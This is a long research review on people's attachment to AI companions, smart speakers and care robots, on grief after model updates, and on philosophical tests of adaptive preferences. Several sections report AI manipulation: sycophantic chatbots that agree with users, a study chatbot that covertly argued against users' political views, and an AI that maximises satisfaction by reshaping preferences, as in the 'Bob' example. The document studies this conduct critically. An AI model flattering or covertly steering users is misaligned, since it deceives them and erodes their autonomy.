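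Interviews with people in romantic relationships with Replika support this. PsyPost's *New study finds users are marrying and having virtual children with AI chatbots* reports that the removal intensely distressed nearly all the participants in one study, who felt that their companion's personality had changed. Many had put effort into shaping that personality, and for them the update also undid that work. The Debrief's *She was and is pregnant with my babies* quotes one woman who told researchers that "in 6 weeks I have my Replika treating me the way I prefer".

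The second event came in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model behind many ChatGPT relationships. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, and didn't retire it permanently until after the period the Reddit study covers. About 17% of the posts in that study were about coping with updates and loss. One member called the week without GPT-4o "crushing in a way I was not expecting", and said the day it returned was one of the five best of their life. Another took on a 13-hour shift to pay for access.

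The first of these members had expected to be sad but underestimated how sad. If attachment builds up through many small steps, people may not know how strong it is until they lose the companion. Their survey answers about how much they would miss the companion could then understate their attachment.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises research by De Freitas and colleagues that compared Reddit posts from before and after both updates. Both updates led to a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness, used more language associated with poor mental health, and wrote more often that their companion's character was gone. In both groups, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

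The comparison is rough because most ChatGPT users have no relationship with it to lose. Distressed users are also more likely than contented ones to post after an update, so posts can become sadder even if the average user doesn't. The findings are good evidence that some users were grieving, but they don't show how many.

### What grief shows about attachment and harm

People might complain about losing any product they have paid for, so De Freitas and colleagues also asked Replika users to predict how they would feel about losing their AI companion and other things. The users expected to be about as disappointed at losing the companion as at losing other favourites, such as an app, a car or a voice assistant, but they expected to mourn it more than anything else except a pet. They felt closer to it than to anyone except a close family member. ChatGPT users, by contrast, ranked ChatGPT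 below all their human relationships for closeness.

Mourning suggests that people didn't regard their companion as interchangeable with others. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), on companions that vanished as China changed its rules on AI, cites research in which users saved memories of their companions and moved them to other platforms or to models on their own computers. They often doubted whether the result was the same companion. This attachment to a particular companion also helps explain why the gap in relationship intensity remained in the study by Hwang and colleagues. Their measure included statements such as "My AI companion is irreplaceable to me". People may enjoy talking to a new chatbot long before they would say that about it.

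Grief, like the sadness in Kirk's trial, doesn't show that the relationship was harmful. It doesn't show that the relationship was good either, because people also miss partners who treated them badly.

But the loss itself can do harm. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites evidence that expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feelings rose immediately after such disruptions. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) argue that discontinuations will become more common as governments require companies to protect vulnerable users, and that no platform has yet designed a considerate way to end these relationships. Attachment makes users vulnerable to a company's decisions even if the relationship was otherwise good for them.

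The studies of both updates measured users' reactions soon afterwards, when people would have been upset whether the relationship had been harming them or meeting a need. To tell which, researchers would need to compare the same people months later with similar users who kept their companions. If those who lost a companion had more friends and were less lonely, that would suggest the relationship had been harming them. If they remained lonelier, it had probably been meeting a need.

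## What long-term studies of voice assistants found

Few people who live with a voice assistant describe it as a partner. More often, they ask a smart speaker for music or the weather. Studies of these devices therefore show which habits form when people talk to a machine for months with little romantic involvement.

Much of the research involves older people, who may find speaking easier than typing, and the studies are usually small. Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults*, cite a review of 22 studies published between 2010 and 2020. The studies had 284 participants in total, about 13 each, and none measured effects on quality of life. A later review, *Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (2025), gave 16 of its 20 studies quality scores of 80% or more. But its appraisal tool judges each study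 by the standards for its design, so a good interview study can get full marks even though it can't show that a speaker caused any change.

### A year with Alexa

Upadhyay, Heung and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults*, interviewed ten residents of an American assisted living community, aged 70 to 86, who had used Amazon's Alexa for at least a year. The startup Soundmind had installed the devices and shown residents how to use them, and staff handed out weekly flyers with commands to try.

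All ten still used Alexa every day. Nine asked it factual questions, eight played music, seven checked the weather and five set alarms. One man asked it for spellings while he did the morning crossword, then put on soft music to shave. Some also exchanged pleasantries with it. For example, one woman wished Alexa a nice night and enjoyed its polite reply.

Reminders were less successful. Several residents wanted them but didn't know how to set them up. One woman, who was waiting to hear whether a growth on her back was cancerous, would have liked Alexa to remind her to call the doctor. Other residents got more prompting than they wanted, including a woman who said Alexa announced the community's activities every 15 minutes. She cancelled the feature and went back to a printed schedule. *The Use of Smart Speakers in Care Home Residents* (2021) similarly found that only 4 of 150 care homes reported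 using reminders spontaneously.

Upadhyay and colleagues think the training helped residents keep using Alexa. They contrast their findings with a 2020 study by Trajkova and Martin-Hammond, in which residents of another care community also had voice assistants for a year but eventually limited or stopped their use. Those residents found it easier to look things up or choose music on a screen. Training may explain the difference, but selection may too, because Upadhyay and colleagues did not interview anyone who had given up on Alexa. They also interviewed each person only once, in late 2020, when pandemic restrictions left residents with little other company.

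Following people from the day they get a device avoids some of these problems. In *Use of Intelligent Voice Assistants by Older Adults with Low Technology Use*, Pradhan, Lazar and Findlater gave seven people Amazon speakers for three weeks, and some kinds of use had already dropped by the end. In *Exploring integration and use of voice assistants with older adults over time*, Grigorovich, Harris and colleagues (2026) gave 20 older adults a Google smart display, a speaker with a screen, for six months. In the first month, participants averaged 50 requests for entertainment such as music, 21.5 for reminders or timers, and 18.7 for weather forecasts. The standard deviations were at least twice the averages, so a few people probably made most of the requests while many hardly used the device. These first-month results can't show which habits lasted.

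These studies offer little evidence that repeated use alone makes people want a voice assistant more. When another device did the job better, many people went back to it.

### Company from a smart speaker

Some people come to value a smart speaker as company. One of the Alexa users said "She listens better than our kids", while another thought that contact with people is what helps with loneliness. Residents also used Alexa to entertain each other, and one man had it tell jokes to people who came to fix things in his room. A woman who preferred Cher gave up on the Alexa in the shared lounge because other residents kept asking for Frank Sinatra.

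The strongest statements of attachment come from five British residents of supported housing, with an average age of 90, who had a Google speaker for eight weeks. A housing provider and a technology company started the project, the house manager picked the participants, and there was no control group. *Like another human being in the room* (Astell and Clayton, 2024) reports that all three participants who were lonely at the start felt less lonely with the speaker.

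One of them, a 92-year-old given the pseudonym Jack, had recently lost his wife after 76 years. The speaker woke him at half past seven, gave him the news, helped with his crossword and played Classic FM until bedtime. He said he would be lost without it, and that losing it "would be like losing somebody in my flat". That answer would count as emotional dependence on any scale that measures distress at losing access. But Jack also relied on the speaker as his alarm clock, radio and record collection. Replacing it with a voice-controlled radio that never answered him would show how much of his attachment came from having company.

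Larger studies have mostly lacked a suitable comparison. Landucci and colleagues describe a 12-week trial in which 34 older adults used either a smart speaker or a smart display. Loneliness fell in both groups, but there was no group without a device. In another study, 291 older people living alone received a speaker, and loneliness fell over two months among frequent users but not among occasional ones. Lonelier people had used the speaker more, so the frequent users had more room to improve and might have improved without it.

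Landucci's eight-month trial randomly assigned 269 people aged 60 or over, all with chronic pain and several other conditions, to receive a health programme on a smart display, the same programme on a laptop, or only their usual care. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their quality of life or pain changed. People with a laptop used the programme more often than people with a smart display, although the researchers had expected the reverse. The programme was designed to help people manage their health, so the trial is a poor test of companionship, but it is evidence against the idea that older people will use something more just because they can talk to it.

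### ElliQ and the 95% figure

ElliQ is a tabletop robot, shaped a bit like a lamp, that Intuition Robotics designed to reduce loneliness among older people. Unlike Alexa, which mostly waits for a command, it starts conversations several times a day. A user in AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* said it asks her each morning how she slept and each evening how her day was.

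*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports that some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ spoke first, and cites other studies in which people found talkative robots intrusive or patronising.

The main published evaluation is *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), some of whose authors worked for Intuition Robotics. ElliQ itself gave a short survey to 278 people in 15 programmes run by health and care organisations, and 173 answered. They had been registered with ElliQ for over nine months on average. Of those who answered, 80% agreed that having ElliQ around made them less lonely, 74% thought their quality of life had become better or much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

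People who answered the survey had used ElliQ on more days than those who didn't. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely with the robot, the share who felt less lonely would fall from 80% to about 50%. Even this worst case excludes people who had used ElliQ for less than 30 days, including those who quickly sent it back, because the survey left them out.

Intuition Robotics reports a higher figure for the same 173 people, stating in *The Results Are In* (Andruszkiewicz, 2023) that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of them. The company may have counted people who chose a milder answer, since including "somewhat better" also raises the share reporting a better quality of life, from 74% to 90%.

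New York State's Office for the Aging, which ran the best-known ElliQ programme, reported a 95% reduction in loneliness, and Newsday repeated the figure. The 95% is much more likely to be the share of people who said they felt less lonely than the amount by which loneliness fell. UTMB (2026), a Texas medical school, presents the company's 95% figure as the share of people who felt less lonely. That measure counts someone who feels slightly less lonely the same as someone who no longer feels lonely at all.

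The New York figure comes from 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days, some of whom were also among the 173. The survey covered a minority of recipients, since more than 300 people in the state had received a robot by September 2023 and the agency planned to distribute 834 (Fortune, 2023).

This evidence is weak mainly because there was no control group. Newsday reports that the state gave out the robots to combat loneliness, so many people may have received one at an especially lonely time and might well have felt better within a few months anyway. Recipients may also have felt better because they got a free device, help setting it up and a sign that the state had remembered them. ElliQ itself asked users whether it had helped, so some may have said yes out of politeness.

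Researchers registered a randomised trial of ElliQ in 2019. According to the trial record, reproduced by Syfrah (2019), they planned to recruit 54 people aged 70 or over who lived alone in Toronto or San Francisco, and give half of them the robot for eight weeks while the others waited. The record lists the trial as completed in July 2020 but gives no results. Four years later, Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next step should be a randomised trial, "half with ElliQ and half with something else". That would be a better comparison than a waiting list because it could show whether ElliQ does more than, for example, regular phone calls from a volunteer.

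In October 2026, the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over for a study of ElliQ, funded by the Texas legislature. Participants will use the robot at home for about eight weeks. The study will look at how they use it and what doesn't fit into their daily routines, which should at least provide evidence about people who don't come to like it.

### A robot with people behind it

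A Japanese trial provides better evidence that a talking device can reduce loneliness, but people wrote much of what it said. Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in or near Tokyo to have a small robot, BOCCO emo, for four weeks or to go without one. Their average age was 82, and nearly all were women.

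On the 20-to-80 loneliness scale, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is about 0.3 standard deviations if the scale's standard deviation is 10. Changes in contact with friends and relatives did not differ significantly between the groups, but the trial had only 34 people in each group and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

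The robot delivered quizzes and reminders automatically, but when someone told it about their day, a trained operator read the message and wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators were on duty day and night, and relatives could also send messages through the robot. The trial therefore tested a way to give isolated people more human contact, and its result may not apply to a robot that generates its own replies.

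*A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (2026) describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, who were allocated to an AI care robot or a control group. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group. The review also covers a study of another robot, Hyodol, in which some groups of users became less lonely, but not by a statistically significant amount.

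### Whether children speak to people as they speak to devices

Parents have worried that children who bark orders at Alexa will start to do the same to people. An opinion piece in a paediatrics journal, discussed in Nautilus, raised similar concerns. In 2018 Amazon and Google introduced optional features that respond to a child's "please".

The experimental evidence is limited and fairly reassuring. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, by Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, describes a lab study of 22 children aged five to ten, who each attended a single session with a parent. According to the University of Washington (2021), the children talked to an animated robot or cactus on a tablet while a researcher in another room supplied its questions. The children learned a new way of talking from the character and were excited to try it on their parents, so a habit can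 carry over from a device to a person. But in a press release quoted by GeekWire, Hiniker said the study had made her more confident that children will distinguish between devices and people.

A child trying out a new trick on a parent is playing, which is different from forgetting to say "please" after three years of giving orders to a speaker. *He Is Just Like Me* (2020), a study of long-term smart speaker use by parents and children, notes that most earlier research observed children in short lab sessions. To test whether speakers make children less polite, researchers would need to record how children speak to their families before a speaker arrives and again a year later, and compare them with children in homes that didn't get one. Without that comparison, they could mistake ordinary changes in how children talk as they grow up for an effect of the device.

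### Assistants built on language models

The assistants in most of these studies matched what someone said to a limited set of commands. One Alexa user complained that he couldn't ask a follow-up question as he would with a person. An assistant built on a large language model can usually handle a loosely worded request, use what the user said earlier and reply with a question. These abilities should remove some of the frustrations that led people to give up on older devices, and they also make a speaker more like the companion chatbots that people become attached to. The conversation probably matters more than the voice, since hearing ChatGPT speak made no significant difference to loneliness in the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues.

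Early home studies of these newer assistants were too short to show whether this happens. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) put Alexa speakers in older people's homes for four weeks but added a ChatGPT-powered feature only in the third week, so participants had it for two weeks at most. The scoping review also describes interviews with 17 people in London and 8 outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka about a companion robot that used a language model. They liked the idea of company but worried about slow replies, shallow conversation and the robot replacing human contact. These opinions of a new device may change after people have lived with one for a year.

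Longer studies will have to account for changes to the devices. Intuition Robotics updates ElliQ's software every three to four weeks, so someone who has had the robot for nine months has used about ten versions of it. During Landucci's trial, Google withdrew a function that the health programme needed, and the researchers had to end it early for eight people. If people talk to a speaker more in the sixth month than in the first, they may have formed a habit, or the speaker may have got better at conversation. A company could help separate these explanations by giving each major update to a random half of its users a few months before the rest.

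## Whether accepting each step amounts to endorsing the result

People usually come to rely on a smart speaker or a chatbot without deciding to, by accepting a little more use each month. They may end up happy with a way of living that they would once have turned down. Philosophers have long asked whether accepting each step counts as approving of the result, mostly about people who learned to want less because they had few options.

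### An invented example

Maya is an invented user. In January she takes 10% of her confidences to an AI and the rest to friends and family. The AI's share rises by five points a month, and each month she is content with the rise. At the start she would have refused anything above 30%. After a year the share is:

10% + 12 × 5 points = 70%

She is content with that too. There are at least four verdicts on what happened to her.

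| Who judges | What they judge | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maya in January | A share of 70% | Refuses it |
| Maya each month | That month's rise | Accepts it, twelve times |
| Maya after a year | A share of 70% | Content with it |
| Someone who knows both ways of living well | A share of 70% | The example leaves this open |

The awkward moment comes in the fifth month, when the share goes from 30% to 35%. If Maya's limit had stayed at 30%, she would have objected then. Perhaps she forgot the limit, never looked at the total, or learned something that changed her mind. Her limit may also depend on where she is now. Suppose she will accept anything up to 20 points above her current share:

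limit = current share + 20 points

In January this rule sets her limit at 30%. When her share reaches 30%, the limit rises to 50%, so 35% doesn't bother her. Her refusal in January and all twelve acceptances follow from the same rule, so she never contradicts herself.

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013) defends stepwise acceptance. He assumes that people tend to resist change, but adapt once it has happened and then resist any change from their new position. He proves that, under certain conditions, a series of steps that each look like an improvement at the time can't lead back to where it started. If it could, someone might approve of every step and end up where they began, and their approval would be no evidence of whether they were better off.

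This helps Maya less than it seems to, because the steps have to be improvements in her eyes and she is merely content with hers. If she would be just as content to lose five points a month, twelve acceptable steps could take her back to 10%, and her acceptance wouldn't show which share is better for her. Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying put, even when they know their preferences will change along the way, but Maya in January would have refused. And he accepts that when people's starting preferences affect where they end up, they may well settle for something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best available. For example, Maya might prefer 70% to both 65% and 75% and still be better off at 20%.

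### Why the figures can't settle it

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, treat the problem mathematically, for AI systems that are supposed to satisfy people's preferences but can also change them. A simplified version of their approach gives each of Maya's months +1 if the share is within the limit of whoever is judging, and −1 if it isn't:

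by Maya's standard in January: 4 × (+1) + 8 × (−1) = −4

by her standard in each month: 12 × (+1) = +12

Scoring a system on the total satisfaction people feel at each moment rewards it for making them easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 the first time, but +100 each time after that, because he now believes them. Over three or more rounds, a system that maximises the total will therefore always convert him.

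Always judging by a user's initial preferences can prevent good changes. A therapy chatbot that stuck to a patient's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences count, and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system's best option was often to do nothing.

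They also point out that people's intuitions about such a case can change with the story, even when the figures stay the same. Suppose a man who confides in nobody joins a support group. At the start he would have refused to share more than 30% of his troubles with it, but after a year he shares 70% and is content. His figures are the same as Maya's, and most people would be glad for him. So a judgement about Maya has to depend on something other than the figures, such as how the change came about or what her new life is like.

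### Elster and the sour grapes

Jon Elster's test is whether people's wants have adapted to what they can get. The title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If someone keeps the grapes from him, he loses nothing he wants. But he thinks them sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for calling the arrangement fair. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. The preface to the 2016 edition adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, they would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction couldn't guide a decision.

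Likewise, Maya's contentment at 70% is informative only if she would not have been content at some other share. Elster's test also depends on why her preference changed. If her closest friend moved abroad in the spring and Maya then decided that friends were exhausting anyway, she is in the fox's position. But if her friends are as available as ever, the chatbot has only added an option. Elster had in mind people whose choices are restricted, so his test can miss someone who drifts because something easier came along.

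Elster thinks deliberately shaping your own wants to fit your circumstances is compatible with autonomy, whereas the fox's preference changes "behind the back" of the fox. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) objects that most preferences form unconsciously, including the desire for food, and that this alone doesn't make them suspect. Colburn instead looks for covert influence, meaning a cause that would no longer explain the preference if the person knew about it. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people come out wanting ice cream and believing it's because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the frames, they must either find their own reason for wanting it or disown the craving.

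A better test for Maya is whether she could know why she confides in the AI and carry on for the same reason. She could if she confides in it because it answers at midnight. But if she does so because it agrees with whatever she says, and she mistakes this for being understood, that may stop being her reason once she notices. In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated that feeling understood accounted for 59% of the AI's gain relative to friends and family as a source of advice. Perceived helpfulness accounted for 48% and better mood for 34%. These shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap.

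That is what one would expect if people mistook agreement for understanding, but it doesn't show that they would stop if they knew the chatbot always agrees. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the users that it does, and then asking everyone whom they would go to for advice. Even then, Colburn's test would be hard to apply to someone who likes both the flattery and getting replies at midnight.

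### Christman and the resistance she might have shown

John Christman's test is based on the history of a desire. He worried that manipulation could be thorough enough to give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires. In his notes to *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he points out that brainwashers could shape a whole life this way, and that the victim might still identify with the desires after learning where they came from. If so, Maya's approval at the end of the year can't be enough.

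Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, she did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted had she attended. Second, her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

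These conditions give two answers about Maya, depending on when she pays attention. She passes if she looks each month at only the latest five-point change, because she doesn't resist it, but she fails if someone shows her the whole year in January, because she does resist that. A reasonable compromise is to have her watch the process as it unfolds with her original limit in mind, which makes the fifth month decisive. If she noticed then that she was exceeding 30%, remembered why she had set that limit, and carried on for a reason she could state, the desire is hers. If she never noticed, the test depends on what she would have done if she had, which nobody observed.

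Mele notes another gap in Christman's account, which requires rationality only in the person's reflection on how the desire developed. Suppose Maya began confiding in the AI because her sister was ill and needed rest. Her sister recovered in June, but Maya still thinks of her as too frail to hear about other people's problems. Maya's desire to confide in the AI may have a faultless history, but it now rests on a belief that one phone call to her sister would correct. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too.

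Christman argues that no way of forming desires is incompatible with autonomy for everyone, because one can always imagine a person who autonomously wants their choices formed that way. Someone whose family gossips, for example, might decide to confide mostly in a chatbot, and could end up doing so 70% of the time without losing autonomy.

### Bruckner and the preference that survives reflection

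Donald Bruckner thinks critics of adaptive preferences pay too much attention to where preferences come from. According to Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it on examining it. A preference qualifies if it could be "autonomously retained", even if the person didn't acquire it autonomously. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich from her talent. As an adult she loves the game, and stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

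To pass Bruckner's test, Maya would have to examine her new habit and her reasons for it, not just be content with it. If she still approved, her preference would deserve respect, whatever she would have said in January. That seems right in many other cases. Many people are glad at 40 of a life they would have refused at 18, and few would say that their view at 18 should have prevailed.

Maya would be judging the switch by standards that the year may have changed. If months of easy agreement have taught her that a good listener never argues, she will hold her sister to that standard and approve of the switch. Breakey accepts that people won't endorse adaptations that turn out to rest on a mistake about what would make them happy. His example, from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, is girls who learn that men value them only for giving pleasure, and who place their hopes in their looks without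 knowing what else could make them happy. Bruckner's test can protect Maya only if she has an accurate idea of what she has given up.

Breakey also distinguishes giving up a hopeless wish from two similar responses. A widower with nobody to talk to may stop longing for company because the longing made him miserable, which Breakey thinks is often wise. He may instead persuade himself that people aren't worth talking to, like the fox, or come to feel that his own troubles don't matter to anyone. In each case he might say in a survey that he is content with his chatbot. Breakey argues that even a wise adaptation gives others a reason to respect what he wants for himself, but is not a good basis for deciding what other people should get. His contentment would not be a reason for a care home to replace volunteer visitors with chatbots.

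The judgement of someone who knows both ways of living would supply the missing information, but it is hard to get. Maya has lived both ways, but a year of change may have affected how she remembers her old friendships. Another person with the same experience may be more sociable than she is, so their judgement may not apply to her. Experience also doesn't always correct mistakes. *Preference Discovery* models people who have stable tastes but must learn them by trying things. Their choices eventually become consistent, but may remain wrong for a lifetime, especially about things they seldom encounter or expect to dislike. For example, someone who expects friends to be judgmental may never tell them enough to find out that they aren't.

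### Learning about AI or caring less about people

The weight Maya's refusal in January deserves depends on why she changed. She may still care about the same things but have learned that AI support is better than she had thought. In that case, her 30% limit rested partly on ignorance. Or an easy substitute may have made her care less about something that takes more effort, such as being known by a friend who sometimes disagrees with her. Then her contentment at the end deserves less weight. The two explanations lead to different predictions.

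| What to look at | If people are learning about AI | If their regard for people is eroding |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of AI after a first try | Rises quickly, most among doubters | Need not change |
| Further months of use | Little more change | Change continues |
| Opinion of friends and family | Stays the same | Falls |
| A good conversation with a person | Easily shifts preferences back | Has less effect than before |

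The short experiments by Shi and colleagues fit well with the idea that users are learning about AI rather than changing their values. People who had wanted to talk to a human initially rated AI's emotional support lower than people who had wanted the AI did. After five minutes with an AI, they rated its support about as highly as the other group had beforehand. A shift that large in five minutes is more plausibly a corrected belief than a change in values. The people who had wanted the AI had not dismissed human support, since they still expected slightly more emotional support from a human.

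Talking to a stranger also shifted participants' preferences back towards people, as we would expect if preferences change through learning, though the conversation would still have been fresh in their minds when they chose.

In the month-long ChatGPT trial, non-personal conversations barely shifted preferences. This doesn't help much to decide between the explanations, because both predict it. Someone who only discusses history with a chatbot gets no evidence about how well it helps after a bad day, and no substitute for a friend either.

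The best evidence for erosion comes from the studies of sycophantic AI by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which people who used a sycophantic AI came to find confiding in others slightly harder and less satisfying than people who used a neutral one. But if erosion were the cause, the shift in whom people would ask for advice should also have kept growing, and it didn't clearly do so. In the British trial of warm and cold chatbots, people grew more attached to the warm ones while enjoying them less. Learning doesn't easily explain that, because finding out that something is less enjoyable should make people want it less. But the trial's result is not evidence that people came to care less about their friends.

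Learning therefore explains most of the measured shifts better than erosion does, at least over a few weeks, but it can be harmful. A sycophantic AI seems understanding whatever the user tells it, so feeling understood by one is poor evidence of being understood. Someone who confides in it because they feel understood may have the same values as before but a false belief about how to satisfy them. By Colburn's standard, this could still undermine their autonomy.

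People's circumstances can also change while their values and beliefs stay the same. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* suggests that people who turn to AI may put less into their relationships and get less practice at the skills friendship needs. Maya's friends might stop calling if she never has any news for them. She could then value them as much as ever and hold accurate beliefs about the chatbot, yet find it much harder to confide in them again than she would have in January.

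### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Maya's example assumes that small changes add up. They don't have to. Suppose that half of any rise in her share wore off each month before the next five points arrived. The total rise would then approach:

5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10 points

Her share would level off at 20%, below her original limit, however many years she carried on.

A large experiment in the summer of 2026 tested whether repeated small influences build up, though it studied political opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot they had built to resemble popular ones. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some people to a version that quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject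 came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. A second group used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, and a third had no persuasion at all.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

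One reason for the small effect is that 40% of the covert group never encountered the argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and then usually in a few sentences. But Velez and colleagues estimate that the shift was only 0.068 even among people who encountered the argument because of the experiment. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over time. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as people whose earlier conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

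Comparing the covert argument with the open conversation somewhat exaggerates the difference, because people in the conversation group gave their opinions straight afterwards. The shift was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the covert argument in the last day, and 0.059 among those who had one in the last week. The researchers warn against treating these figures as causal, since people's own behaviour determined who had a recent opening, but the pattern is what one would expect if the effect of each mention wore off. Some of a conversation's effect can last. In a side experiment, a chatbot that spoke well of social media moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

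The experiment is good evidence against assuming that small influences must accumulate. It is much weaker evidence about companions, because most participants probably seldom thought about basic income, and because the covert chatbot had to wait for an opening to argue against what they already believed. A companion can offer warmth or agreement, which people enjoy, in every reply. Confiding in a chatbot may also make it easier to confide in it again, whereas having an opinion about basic income doesn't lead to more conversations about it.

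Participants also noticed some of what the covert chatbot was doing, rating it as slightly more biased than the normal one and being slightly less willing to keep using it. A companion that flatters its users may not put them off in the same way.

The large effect of the open conversation suggests that much of Maya's 60-point rise might have happened on two or three evenings, rather than in twelve equal steps. One might have been like the evening when a participant in the five-week Microsoft study cried to ChatGPT after a fight with a partner. Maya would then have had a few clear chances to notice that something was changing, and a researcher who asked her about an ordinary month would probably miss them.

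## What the studies cannot show about value change

Researchers would need all four verdicts on the change to tell whether a real user had ended up like Maya. The main studies were designed to answer other questions and collected only parts of those verdicts.

### Which verdicts the studies collected

| Study | Judgement at the start | Acceptance of each step | Approval at the end | Judgement from experience of both |
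|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | No, only general attitudes | No, only weekly attachment | No, only perceived change | No |
| Shi and colleagues, 28 days | No, only choice of confidant | No | No, only choice of confidant | No |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | No | No, only weekly advice preferences | No, only satisfaction with social life | No |
| Hwang and colleagues, four sessions | No | No, only weekly ratings of the chatbot | No | No |
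| Zhang and colleagues, about a year | No | No | No, only use and well-being | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, two-week break | No | No | No | Partly, in written reflections |

As far as the published descriptions show, none of the six studies asked participants at the start to judge the state they later reached. Kirk and colleagues came closest by asking participants, before the first conversation, how likely they were to seek AI companionship and whether relationships between people and AI are acceptable. But people can expect to do something they don't want to do, as when a smoker thinks she will probably still smoke in a year and wishes she wouldn't. They may also find AI relationships acceptable for others without wanting one themselves.

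Those answers could still be useful. Kirk and colleagues used them, along with people's preferences about how an AI should behave, to classify 44% of participants as sceptics and the rest as enthusiasts. In a new analysis, researchers could identify participants who had called AI relationships unacceptable but were sad to lose the chatbot a month later, and read the reflections they wrote on the last day. These participants would be the closest match to Maya in the existing data, though they probably hadn't objected to something like ten minutes a day with a research chatbot.

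On the last day, participants also said whether they had become more or less likely to seek AI companionship. The researchers could compare these answers with before-and-after ratings of the same intention to check whether people noticed their own change. Someone whose rating rose by 20 points but who reported no change can hardly have endorsed the increase.

The trial also shows why a new value is hard to tell from a new belief. After a month, people with a warm chatbot scored 4.9 points higher than those with a cold one on a 100-point scale of belief that AI is conscious or has feelings, though most still thought it wasn't conscious. If one of them starts to care how the chatbot is treated, she may have come to value something new, or she may always have cared about anything that can suffer and now suspects that the chatbot can. To tell which, researchers would have to measure both the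 belief and the concern in the same person.

The two-week break provides part of the fourth verdict, because participants had recently lived both with and without AI assistants. However, Zhao and colleagues asked them how their social interactions had changed, not which way of living they preferred. The young adults interviewed about their AI romances did judge the relationship as a whole, but only afterwards.

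### Who was left to ask

Zhang and colleagues kept 37.1% of their Character.AI users for the second survey. Roughly 704 of the 743 people lost, or about 60% of the original sample, were no longer active on Prolific, the site used to recruit them, so the researchers couldn't contact them.

People leaving Prolific could bias the results, because those who returned for the second survey differed from those who didn't in both chatbot use and happiness. Other things being equal, a user one standard deviation above average in intensity of use had about 37% lower odds of returning, and one who was that much happier had about 27% lower odds. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned for the second. Because happier people were less likely to return, part of that gap would have appeared even if nobody had become less satisfied.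 The main models adjust for each returning person's starting score, which removes this particular problem.

Estimates of change can still be wrong if the change affected who returned for the follow-up. Suppose that, of 100 heavy users, 50 lose one point of well-being over the year, 50 stay the same, and only 30 of the 100 return. The true average change is −0.5, but the average among those who return depends on how many of them come from each group.

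| Who returns | Average change in the survey |
|---|---|
| 10 who got worse and 20 who stayed the same | −0.33 |
| 15 of each | −0.50 |
| 20 who got worse and 10 who stayed the same | −0.67 |

The first row shows the result if unhappy people stop answering surveys, and the last shows the result if contented people do. Retention is 30% in every row, so we can't tell the direction of the bias from the retention rate. Studies of value change would face the same problem. People who have come to care less about others may be less likely to answer a researcher's email, while people alarmed by their own use may have deleted the app and anything that reminded them of it.

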